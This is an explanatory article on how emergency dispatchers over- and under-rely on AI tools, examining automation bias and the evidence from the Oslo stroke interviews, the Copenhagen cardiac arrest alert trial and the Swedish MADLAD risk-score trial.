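# Overreliance on AI analysis by emergency operators: training, cross-checking and human override

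## What emergency operators do with AI, and how reliance goes wrong

Emergency operators take emergency calls, send ambulances, fire crews and police, and monitor cameras and sensors whose alerts can start a response. They mostly work with little information. For example, an operator may have to decide how quickly to send help based on a stranger's description of a collapse, without seeing the patient. AI systems now supply some of that information. They transcribe speech, estimate how ill a patient is, flag possible guns on camera feeds and, in some centres, answer the phone.

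An operator who trusts such a system too much can leave a sick patient waiting because of a low score, or, by trusting it too little, dismiss a correct warning about a problem no one in the room had noticed. The usual remedies are to train operators, have them check the output against other evidence, and let them override the machine. How much these help depends a good deal on what an operator can do in the minute or so that a call allows.

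### One call, from answer to dispatch

Emergency medical dispatchers in Oslo still worked without AI in 2022, when Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues interviewed 15 of them for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024). A specially trained nurse or paramedic answers every call to the medical emergency number, without any screening first. The dispatcher finds out what is wrong and opens one of 39 symptom cards in a national guide. Each card lists criteria from most to least acute, and the dispatcher reads down until one fits. That criterion sets the priority as red for an acute threat to life, yellow for urgent, or green for neither. For a suspected stroke, the nearest ambulance leaves with lights and sirens. Low-urgency calls go to a general practitioner.

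Emergency centres can now use AI at almost every step of an emergency call, even before an operator picks up. Some short-staffed centres use it to handle non-emergency calls, according to NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned to phase in a similar service in several languages.

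Software can transcribe, translate and summarise a caller's conversation with the operator. Other software searches the call for signs of one condition, such as cardiac arrest, or scores patients so that the operator can rank those who are waiting. Dispatchers in Copenhagen took part in a trial of the cardiac arrest software. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, certain keywords trigger an alert to a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). CISA also lists devices that can report an emergency without a caller, including microphones that detect gunfire and wildfire sensors that can send thermal images to the operator.

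NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, calls AI a "decision-support tool" and in the same fact sheet credits it with automating the first detection and triage of calls. Those are different jobs, and they leave the operator with different amounts to do:

- A system that **informs** supplies material for the operator's own judgement, such as a transcript, a translation or a camera image.
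- A system that **recommends** proposes a conclusion, for example that this patient is in cardiac arrest or that this one can wait. The operator can accept or refuse it.
- A system that **acts** does something by itself, such as handling a non-emergency call from greeting to goodbye.

Human override is best suited to systems that make recommendations, because the operator can see a recommendation and reject it. A mistranslated word is harder to catch because it becomes part of what the operator believes the caller said, and the operator must notice the mistake before overriding it. When a system acts on a call itself, the operator may never learn that the call took place.

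### How common it is

The newest figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey, which Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported for the trade site EMS1 on 3 December 2026. It puts the share of US 911 centres that are using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42%. This probably overstates adoption, since a centre that is only evaluating AI counts the same as one that runs it on every call. The share is also uncertain because the respondents were 740 individual emergency communications professionals. Several may work at the same large centre, and staff with an interest in AI may be more likely to reply. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work (transcription, non-emergency calls, translation) and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

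An earlier survey, run jointly by the software vendor Carbyne and NENA, the association of 911 professionals, drew 1,379 responses, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Among respondents who had already adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. (This survey also includes a 42% figure, but that is the share who were not yet using AI and were interested in doing so.) So in 2025 AI was used much more to inform operators than to recommend or take action. That may change, since 49% of respondents named automated triage when asked what would most relieve their workload, behind translation at 55% and ahead of transcription at 41%. The trade site Police1,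 writing about the same survey, also expected agencies to invest in remote and on-demand staff for non-emergency queues.

Agencies have adopted AI faster than they have written rules for it. PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026) covered 1,975 people across police, corrections, fire, ambulance and emergency communications, 22.8% of whom had used AI to support operations. Half of the agencies using AI had no formal policy on it. PowerDMS sells software for managing such policies, so it has an interest in reporting a gap, but one well-documented case also suggests that the gap exists. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

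### Too much reliance and too little

*Overreliance* means acting on a system's output when the available evidence should have led the operator to doubt it. *Underreliance* means disregarding the output when following it would have been the better decision. A wrong outcome doesn't prove either one, though this is easy to forget in hindsight. An operator who follows a false alert with no reason to suspect it is unlucky rather than overreliant.

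Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. The European Union's AI Act also uses this term. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two errors that the bias produces.

An *error of commission* is following wrong advice. Suppose a caller reports that her father's face has dropped on one side, but the operator leaves him in the queue because the AI gave the call a low risk score. The caller's description was evidence that the score was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a much larger case that didn't involve AI, in which faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those in charge chose to believe that hundreds of them were stealing rather than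 accept that the software was faulty.

An operator makes an *error of omission* by missing a problem that the system did not flag. Suppose a centre has software that alerts operators to suspected cardiac arrest. A caller says that her husband has fainted, no alert appears, and the operator skips the usual question about his breathing. The operator took the lack of an alert as evidence against cardiac arrest, but the line could have been too noisy for the software to detect anything.

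*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It builds up over weeks and may cause no harm for a long time. A call-taker who compared every AI summary with the call in the first month may, after several hundred good ones, forward the next to the ambulance crew unread. If that summary is correct, the habit gets a little stronger. Kahn and colleagues quote a president of the carmaker Tesla who tested its Autopilot in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. Some of this reduced checking is reasonable, because nobody with callers waiting can reread everything and a tool that needs full checking saves no time. But the rare bad summary looks just like the good ones.

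Trust may also spread from one tool to another. Kahn and colleagues mention a study in which drivers who first encountered a capable automated system carried their trust over to other, possibly weaker ones. If operators behave the same way, a year of good transcripts could lead them to trust a mediocre triage score on the same screen. Nobody seems to have tested this in a dispatch centre.

Underreliance gets less attention in this literature, but Kahn and colleagues include one case, on the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, in which a bias against the automation caused harm. A dispatch operator would make a similar error by believing a caller who says the patient is "sort of breathing" over software that has correctly flagged a cardiac arrest.

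### Measuring a system, or a person

Whether an operator should follow an alert depends on how often such alerts are right. Three measures describe this, for people as well as software. Jamtli and colleagues report two of them for the Oslo dispatchers, from an earlier study of stroke calls at the same centre.

*Sensitivity* is the share of emergencies of a given kind that a system or person detects. In Oslo, dispatchers' sensitivity for stroke was 77%, so they missed 23 of every 100 stroke patients. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. In Oslo it was 16%, so 84 of every 100 calls that dispatchers treated as strokes were something else. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the emergency that a system or person leaves unflagged.

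An AI tool with high specificity can still have a poor positive predictive value when the emergency is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 callers have a stroke, and the tool correctly flags 77 of them. With a specificity of 96%, it would also wrongly flag 4% of the other 9,900 callers, or about 400 people.

A low positive predictive value also makes reliance hard for an outside observer to judge. An operator who dismissed every alert from a system with Oslo's figures would be right five times in six, but would miss every stroke the system had caught. Counting how often operators follow or dismiss alerts is therefore of little use without also measuring the consequences of each choice.

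The Oslo dispatchers erred on the side of sending help. Many said that they followed the symptom cards to the letter and sent ambulances that, in their own professional judgement, nobody needed. Jamtli and colleagues point out that such a guide is meant to leave room for expertise. The dispatchers followed it mainly because they had been trained to and because it protected them when someone complained, rather than because they believed the cards. One called it a "lifeline", and another quoted a supervisor as saying, "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance."

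The cards are a printed protocol, so this is not evidence of automation bias towards AI, but it does suggest a cause of overreliance other than the operator's own thinking. If operators risk their careers by overriding the output but not by following it, they will follow recommendations they doubt, and a course on cognitive bias will not change that.

### Why checking is hard in this work

*Cross-checking* means testing a system's output against information from outside the system. Kahn and colleagues list time limits, workload and stress among the factors that can worsen or reduce automation bias. These factors make up most of the problem in a dispatch centre, but the study does not examine them.

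Norwegian rules require staff to answer 90% of medical emergency calls within 10 seconds, and the Oslo centre takes more than 260,000 calls a year. All 15 dispatchers described an exceptional workload, too few staff and frequent queues, and they felt compelled to keep calls short. Most of them considered a patient's medical history and medication highly relevant when they were in doubt about a stroke, but they skipped those questions under pressure. They could seldom ask a colleague or the on-call physician because everyone was busy.

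In the earlier Oslo study, dispatchers spent a median of 55 seconds assessing the strokes they missed. Jamtli and colleagues lean towards the view that haste caused the misses, but the misjudgments could also partly explain the short assessments, because a dispatcher who has wrongly decided that a case is minor has no reason to stay on the line. Either way, a two-minute check would not have fitted into those calls.

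Missing information is a separate obstacle that more staff would not remove. The dispatcher cannot see or examine the patient, so the dispatcher and the software that analyses the call both depend on the caller. If a frightened relative describes the patient's breathing wrongly, both can be wrong, and their agreement confirms very little. A real cross-check needs new information, usually from another question to the caller, but the workload had led operators to ask fewer questions.

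The operator would also need to know which callers the software handles badly. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo in Seattle warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and the fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023 with the warning still unaddressed. A call-taker who does not know that a tool may handle some accents badly has no reason to doubt it more on those calls.

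The Oslo centre also had no system for telling dispatchers how their cases turned out, and one dispatcher said it was very rare to learn what the patient's problem had been. An annual recertification used to include a review of real calls, but the centre had recently let it lapse because of the workload and the need to train new employees. People learn when to trust a tool largely by seeing it succeed and fail. An operator who never learns the outcome may therefore believe they were right to override a correct alert or follow a false one.

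The interviewees were volunteers from one centre, with a median of two years in the job. The interviews record what dispatchers believe hindered them, but don't measure how many errors resulted. Jamtli and colleagues expect the findings on workload and feedback to hold in other centres, which seems plausible, since dispatchers outside Norway also face call queues and can't see their patients.

They propose more AI for patients with vague symptoms such as dizziness or confusion. AI would help most with these patients, since 87% of the strokes that Oslo dispatchers did recognise came with plain signs in the face, arm or speech, which dispatchers find easy. But these are also the cases where an operator could do least to check the AI. If an alert is based on a drooping face, the dispatcher can ask the caller to look at the patient. For an elderly man who has become confused, which might be due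 to a stroke or an infection, several dispatchers had little more to go on than how suddenly the confusion had begun.

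## Copenhagen: cardiac arrest alerts that dispatchers did not follow

A dispatcher can check more when the suspected problem is cardiac arrest than when an elderly man is confused. The patient is unconscious and not breathing normally, and a caller beside the patient can usually answer questions about both. Speed also matters more than in almost any other call, because the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Dispatchers in Copenhagen still missed about a quarter of cardiac arrests and gave those callers no instructions for chest compressions.

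The city's emergency medical service hoped to fix this with software that could recognise a cardiac arrest from the words of the call. The service began working with Corti, a newly founded Danish company, in 2016, according to the slides *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, 2017).

### How the alert worked

The software used a speech recognition model to transcribe each call live and a classifier to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest from the text. The classifier updated its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

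*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethics assessment that two of the project's initiators helped to write, gives an example of how an alert is triggered. If a caller says that the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again, and the alert goes off. An earlier version also used background sound, which can include agonal breathing, the gasping that sometimes continues after the heart has stopped. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar noises, so the developers dropped background sound to reduce false alerts. They kept both sides of the conversation, so a dispatcher who had started asking about cardiac arrest might raise the probability.

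In the version that Copenhagen put into use, the alert showed dispatchers neither a confidence level nor the words that had triggered it, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). By contrast, a mock-up alert in the 2017 slides gave a likelihood of over 90% and suggested chest compressions after a caller described breathing that sounded like snoring.

Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. According to the report of the later trial, they could either ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a physician. Amann and colleagues write that the dispatcher first asked the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and then decided. Under this second version, a dispatcher who asked again and was told that the patient was breathing had followed the protocol even if no ambulance was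 sent.

### What the software could do alone

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognized 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It recognized 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed and missed only 10 that they had recognized. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

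The software's positive predictive value was 21%, so almost four in five of its alerts would have been false. Blomberg and colleagues thought this acceptable for an "awareness flag" prompting dispatchers to pay closer attention to breathing and consciousness, but not for a system that sent ambulances by itself. The sensitivity figure was also based on the software's output at the end of each recording, when an alert would be too late to help. They called for a randomised trial, and one was already under way using the same software without retraining.

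### The trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software processed 169,049 calls. It missed another quarter of the centre's calls because the server was too small and kept going down. Whenever the software flagged a possible arrest, the system used a random number to determine whether to show the dispatcher the alert. In the control group, it recorded the time of the alert but did not display the alert.

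A Copenhagen trial randomised 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed arrests eligible for analysis. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They started giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% without, which was also not a significant difference.

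The trial could have missed a modest benefit from the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, roughly the gap between the software and dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and most of these were arrests that people could recognise too. Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

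The trial also randomised calls rather than dispatchers, so the same dispatchers worked in both groups. Anyone who learned from the alerts to listen for certain phrases would have done better on control calls too. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and it would have made the alerts look less useful than they were.

The small difference in recognition speed is harder to explain away. Visible alerts appeared 1.39 minutes into the call on average, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. In the control group, dispatchers recognised it about 22 seconds after an alert they could not see.

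### The false alerts that left the analysis

Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls after randomisation. Of those excluded, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest. The others included repeat calls, calls from the police and cases where someone had already started resuscitation.

The exclusion is defensible for the main question, because a dispatcher can't recognise an arrest that isn't happening and the rule applied equally to both groups. But it removed the calls in which the alerts could do harm. The system randomly showed dispatchers 2,122 of the false alerts and suppressed the other 2,161. Comparing these two sets would have shown whether false alerts led dispatchers to send vehicles they would otherwise have kept back, which would have been a clean test of overreliance in a working dispatch centre. The published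 results pool the two sets instead.

So the trial doesn't show whether dispatchers dismissed alerts indiscriminately or were good at telling false alerts from true ones. Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts, which goes further than the published figures support. Dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests for which they saw an alert. They missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen, and the alert did not make them noticeably faster in the rest.

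### Why four alerts in five were wrong

People had worried about the number of false alerts from the start. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) repeated a complaint from The Verge, a technology news site, that nobody outside the project knew how many there were. The trial measured the number, which is mostly explained by how rare cardiac arrest is.

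Of the 169,049 calls that the software processed, 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests that had not begun in front of an ambulance crew. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, the software flagged about 944 of them. With a specificity of 97.4%, it also wrongly flagged about 4,370 of the other 167,939 calls. That makes roughly 5,310 alerts, of which a little under 18% were correct.

The same arithmetic works for the dispatchers, whose sensitivity and specificity Blomberg and colleagues measured over the same calls:

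| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |
| Arrests found, of 1,110 | about 944 | about 860 |
| False alarms | about 4,370 | about 670 |

The 2.2-point gap in specificity multiplies the false alarms by more than six. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the software would have needed a specificity of about 99.4%. A higher threshold would have brought it closer to that figure, but it would also have missed more arrests. The project's leaders favoured sensitivity because they considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alert. Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the particular balance the leaders chose.

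The dispatchers' figures are probably less reliable than the software's, because a dispatcher's suspicion has no timestamp unless someone says it aloud or types it. For the 2014 recordings, in which the dispatchers' positive predictive value was only 33%, the researchers identified false suspicions by searching the dispatch logs for words such as "lifeless".

### The price of obeying every alert

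Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert, including the suppressed ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 with a visible alert and 32 with a suppressed one. They would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who did not need it, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968, an increase of 2.7%.

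The increase is so small because dispatchers had already sent the full response in nearly two thirds of the false alerts, or about 2,760 calls. That is far more than the roughly 670 calls in which they wrongly believed that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Presumably many of the patients who got the full response were unconscious or gravely ill for some other reason and needed a fast ambulance anyway.

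Still, 1,519 extra responses for 54 arrests comes to 28 for each arrest, or about three a day over the trial. Each would also have occupied a physician's vehicle, so another patient might have waited longer. The 2.7% rise in ambulances doesn't show how much strain this would have put on the physicians' vehicles. Some callers would have started compressions on a person whose heart was beating, which can break ribs, although a patient who isn't in arrest will usually react soon.

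The 54 patients lost minutes of resuscitation. Dispatchers gave compression instructions in only about 70% of the arrests they recognised. At that rate, recognising all 54 arrests would have got instructions to fewer than 40 more callers. Fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so probably a handful of lives were at stake over the 16 months, though nobody measured the number. The project's leaders told Zicari and colleagues that a study of survival would have needed several centres or about eight years.

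The service has to decide whether recognising one cardiac arrest earlier justifies 28 emergency responses, and reasonable services could differ. The case for asking the caller again is much clearer, because two short questions take a few seconds and the centre had fewer than nine false alerts a day among several hundred calls. If dispatchers were skipping those questions when an alert appeared, they were relying on the alerts too little.

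It is less clear how many arrests the questions would have caught. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had asked about breathing in 93% of the arrests that only the software recognised, and about consciousness in 87%. One likely reason they still missed these arrests is agonal breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* and found that callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. A caller who has just said the patient is breathing will probably say so again. Asking what the breathing sounds like might help more, because callers describe agonal breathing as gasping, snoring or weak.

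### Why the alerts changed so little

Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers responded as they did. The existing explanations are mostly informed guesses. Some would explain why alerts didn't speed up the recognition of arrests that dispatchers would have identified anyway, and others why dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite the alerts.

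Timing explains fairly well why the alerts did not speed up recognition. Dispatchers in the control group recognised arrests an average of 22 seconds after an alert they couldn't see, so many of the visible alerts probably appeared when the dispatcher was already close to recognising the arrest. The dispatcher's own questions may have helped to trigger them. When an alert confirms a suspicion, a conscientious dispatcher still has to find out whether the patient is breathing. The timing varied widely, however, and in some of the 2014 calls the software was minutes ahead of the dispatcher. The trial's timestamps could show whether dispatchers gained time on calls like those, but Blomberg and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

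False alarms are the most obvious possible explanation for the 22 missed arrests. Timing can't explain them, because in those calls the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. The centre had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw around 40 alerts during the trial, or about one every 12 days. About seven of the 40 were right. The dispatchers also had no structured way to learn from ambulance crews how cases turned out, so they may not have known which alerts were right.

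The overall accuracy of 18% also overstates the accuracy of the alerts that mattered most, those the dispatcher disagreed with. Most of the correct alerts were for arrests that the dispatcher also recognised. The alerts that dispatchers still disagreed with at the end of the call were for 54 arrests they had missed and at least 3,600 calls they had correctly judged not to be arrests. Dispatchers were therefore right in more than 98% of these disagreements. People in that position would probably come to discount the alerts, and it would be hard to call that irrational.

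The idea that false alarms wore down dispatchers' trust is plausible but untested. If it is right, dispatchers should have responded better to their first few alerts than to their thirtieth, and worse just after a false one. Blomberg and colleagues recorded the time of every alert and whether the dispatcher heeded it, so someone could check. Without that analysis, the trial shows that the alerts had low accuracy and that dispatchers responded little to them, but not whether one caused the other.

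The trial may also have made the software look worse than it was. With half the alerts suppressed and a quarter of calls unprocessed, dispatchers saw an alert in only about a third of all cardiac arrests. They knew they were in a study, but a system with a sensitivity of 85% would still have seemed to them to miss most arrests. A centre that used the software normally would not have this problem.

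Amann and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the alerts gave no reasons. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could obey or ignore it, but could not assess its basis. If the screen had highlighted the words "he's sort of snoring", the dispatcher could have seen whether the software had detected something important or got the words wrong. The idea is appealing, particularly because a highlighted phrase would suggest what to ask next, but the trial cannot show whether it would help, since every alert came without reasons. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system and made its errors harder to spot. A dispatcher in the middle of a call has very little time to read an explanation, and one produced by a second model may not reflect how the first model reached its result.

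Dispatchers received little training. The lead researcher presented the system and the protocol in one-hour sessions at four staff meetings. For a month before the trial, every alert was visible so that most dispatchers would see at least one, and the researcher was in the centre to answer questions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have provided more education. They may be right, but all the dispatchers had the same preparation, so the trial can't show that more of it would have helped. It is also unclear what a longer course should have taught. Telling dispatchers to trust the alerts more would have meant asking them to act on warnings that were usually wrong. Teaching them to treat each alert as a prompt to ask one better question about breathing seems more promising, but nobody has tested that here.

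Zicari and colleagues also suggest that dispatchers may not have noticed the alert or may have found it easy to dismiss. It was a silent display that did not interrupt their work. Dispatchers had helped design it in workshops, and perhaps they made it easy to ignore. The trial counted alerts as ignored whether dispatchers missed them or considered and rejected them, although missed alerts call for a better screen and rejected ones for a more accurate model.

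### What became of the system

Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results came out. Blomberg and colleagues had written that, before adopting such a tool, the service should consider whether more training could improve compliance. They also wanted fewer false alerts. According to Zicari and colleagues, the system was not certified as a medical device in 2021. Amann and colleagues still described it as in use in 2022. On its website, Corti presents the Copenhagen project as a success and credits the software with helping operators make time-sensitive diagnoses, a claim the trial doesn't support for cardiac arrest.

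Later research has mostly returned to recordings. Nikolaj Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, looked at the characteristics of the calls in which the model had failed during the trial period. Another retrospective study, *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, examined how such software performs at different false alarm rates. This is useful for choosing a threshold, but recordings can't show what a dispatcher will do with an alert. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers to recognise cardiac arrest. (A Swedish trial in dispatch centres tested a different kind of tool, a risk score for ranking patients.)

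The approach has since spread to other conditions and places. A doctoral researcher in Denmark worked with Corti to train a model that recognises stroke from emergency calls, according to the 2024 research report of Præhospitalt Center, a Danish emergency service. In 2026 it emerged that Seattle's fire department had been using Corti's software on medical calls without disclosing it. The department started using the software to support triage in 2021 and added live prompts for routing callers to a nurse line in December 2023, according to The Next Web. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, was one of the researchers on the Copenhagen trial.

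## Uppsala and Västmanland: when dispatchers followed the risk score and when they overrode it

Dispatchers at two Swedish centres followed an AI tool's advice about four times in five, and a randomised trial found that their choices improved slightly. The tool ranked patients who were already waiting for an ambulance. Following its advice required no extra vehicles, because the ambulance was going to one of them anyway. In Copenhagen, by contrast, acting on a cardiac arrest alert meant sending an ambulance and a physician, and the alert was usually wrong.

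*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MADLAD trial, which ran from February 2021 to December 2024.

### Two patients and one ambulance

Uppsala and Västmanland together have about half a million inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak hours. In each dispatch centre, two or three nurses answer calls and one ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. Priority 1 patients get an ambulance with lights and sirens, and the centres usually keep one in reserve for them. Priority 2 patients need an ambulance but can wait. At busy times several of them are waiting, and when an ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher has to choose which patient gets it.

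The tool uses what the nurses recorded during the calls, including the patient's age, the answers to a structured set of questions and the free-text notes. It estimates how likely each patient is to have four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the ambulance crew first assesses the patient
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew, such as medication or oxygen
- admission to hospital within 72 hours, or death within 30 days

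It then combines these into one risk score, with weights of 4:2:1:1. The method is gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, had tested an earlier version of the risk score on records from Uppsala. They used the concordance index, the probability that a score ranks a patient who has a given outcome above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score reached 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the outcome, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for the priorities nurses had assigned. The records ranged from cardiac arrests to minor complaints. The patients in the trial were probably harder to tell apart, because a nurse had already judged all of them to be fairly low-risk.

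In the trial, the dispatcher first had to rule out situations in which something other than medical risk would decide who got the ambulance, such as one patient being much closer to it, lying outdoors in the cold, or already having health workers present. The dispatcher then ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button, and the server randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the intervention group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In the control group, the server stored the scores without showing them.

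In both groups, the protocol required the dispatcher to talk to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. This could serve as a cross-check, because the model uses only what a nurse typed or ticked, while the nurse has heard the caller and may remember details that aren't in the notes.

### A small improvement on weak evidence

The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Ambulance crews usually took the measurements when they reached the patient. A choice counted as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest score or tied for it.

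Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of those with a visible score and 62.5% of those without (odds ratio 1.28, P = .047). Random choice would have been correct in 55.7%, so dispatchers beat chance by nearly 13 points with the score and about 7 without it. Spangler and colleagues think the margin over chance may be small because such patients are hard to rank by telephone.

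The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, so the true improvement could be anything from nothing to nearly twice what the trial found. For each vital sign, 4% to 5% of the values were still missing after the researchers had searched the hospital records. They used multiple imputation, which fills the gaps with several sets of plausible, partly random values and pools the results. Changing the seed that starts the random number generator can change whether the result is statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues point this out and advise readers not to treat the p-value as a yes-or-no verdict.

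The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good. Even 1,500 would probably have been too few. They expected the score to raise accuracy from 65.3% to 70.3%, and by the standard formula a trial needs about 2,700 situations to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

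Some dispatchers also seem to have got round the randomisation. The researchers had expected dispatchers assigned to the control group to press the button again, so the software gave the same set of patients the same assignment each time, but dispatchers could get round this by adding another patient to the list. The researchers excluded 350 of the 1,845 randomisations, nearly all because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending any of them an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the control group, more than chance would readily explain. After all exclusions, 660 situations remained in the intervention group and 585 in the control group.

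The patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, and Spangler and colleagues think the imbalance is unlikely to have biased the results. Bias is still possible, because dispatchers have most reason to press again when the choice is hard, and comparing age and sex wouldn't show whether one group had more hard choices.

Lee, Kim and Chang take a harsher view in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review published in September 2026. They found 18 studies published since 2021, of which only MADLAD and the Copenhagen trial were randomised. They rated MADLAD at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". They concluded that the two trials together show no consistent improvement in dispatch.

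The rating seems fair given the repeated randomisations and the many exclusions, although only one reviewer made it. The verdict on consistency is less informative because the two tools did such different jobs. A silent alert about one rare condition could easily fail even if a ranking the dispatcher had requested succeeds.

### How much of the agreement was reliance

Dispatchers who could see the score sent the ambulance to the top-scored patient in 80.9% of situations. This overstates how much they relied on it, because they would often have chosen the same patient anyway. In the control group, they chose the top-scored patient in 54.0% of situations without knowing the score. (Picking at random would have matched it a little under half the time, so the dispatchers and the model had quite different ideas about who was sickest.)

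If the two groups were otherwise alike, dispatchers in the intervention group would have disagreed with the score in 46% of situations had they not seen it. After seeing it, they still went against it in 19%. Seeing the score therefore changed their choice in about 27% of situations, or nearly six in ten of the potential disagreements.

Dispatchers also sent the ambulance sooner when they could see the score, a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button compared with 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues suggest that the tool sped up the decision, but it may also have shortened the conversation with the nurses. A dispatcher who already has an answer on the screen might ask a nurse to confirm it instead of asking which patient sounded worse. The researchers did not plan the time comparison in advance, and it can't distinguish a quicker decision from a weaker cross-check. The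 patients who got the first ambulance had typically waited about half an hour for it, so saving two minutes would not justify losing the nurse's opinion.

The researchers found no clear change in compliance over time. They estimated that the odds of following the score fell by 2% a month, with a confidence interval that just includes no change (P = .07). If the decline was real and steady, compliance would have fallen from roughly 87% to 73% over 46 months. The results are consistent with either a stable habit or a slow loss of trust. Dispatchers' choices in the control group did not improve over time, so there is no sign that they learned from the tool to rank patients better by themselves.

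### What the overrides cost

Dispatchers overrode the score in about 126 of the 660 situations in which they saw it. Spangler and colleagues estimated after the trial that if dispatchers had never overridden the score, the ambulance would have gone first to the patient with the highest NEWS in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%.

The gap of 3.9 percentage points is about 26 situations, and all of it must come from the 126 overrides, because the dispatcher and the model chose the same patient in every other situation. Among the overrides, the model's choice was therefore correct about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's. This estimate is rough and also post hoc.

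It is possible to go one step further. At least three quarters of the situations involved only two patients. When a dispatcher and a model pick different patients out of two, the average of their accuracies is the accuracy of a coin toss. Using the trial's 55.7% for that, the dispatchers' overrides would have been correct about 45% of the time and the advice they rejected about 66%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because both choices count as correct in a tie.)

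The 20-point gap is based on only 126 overrides, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The overrides probably lowered accuracy, but by how much is very uncertain.

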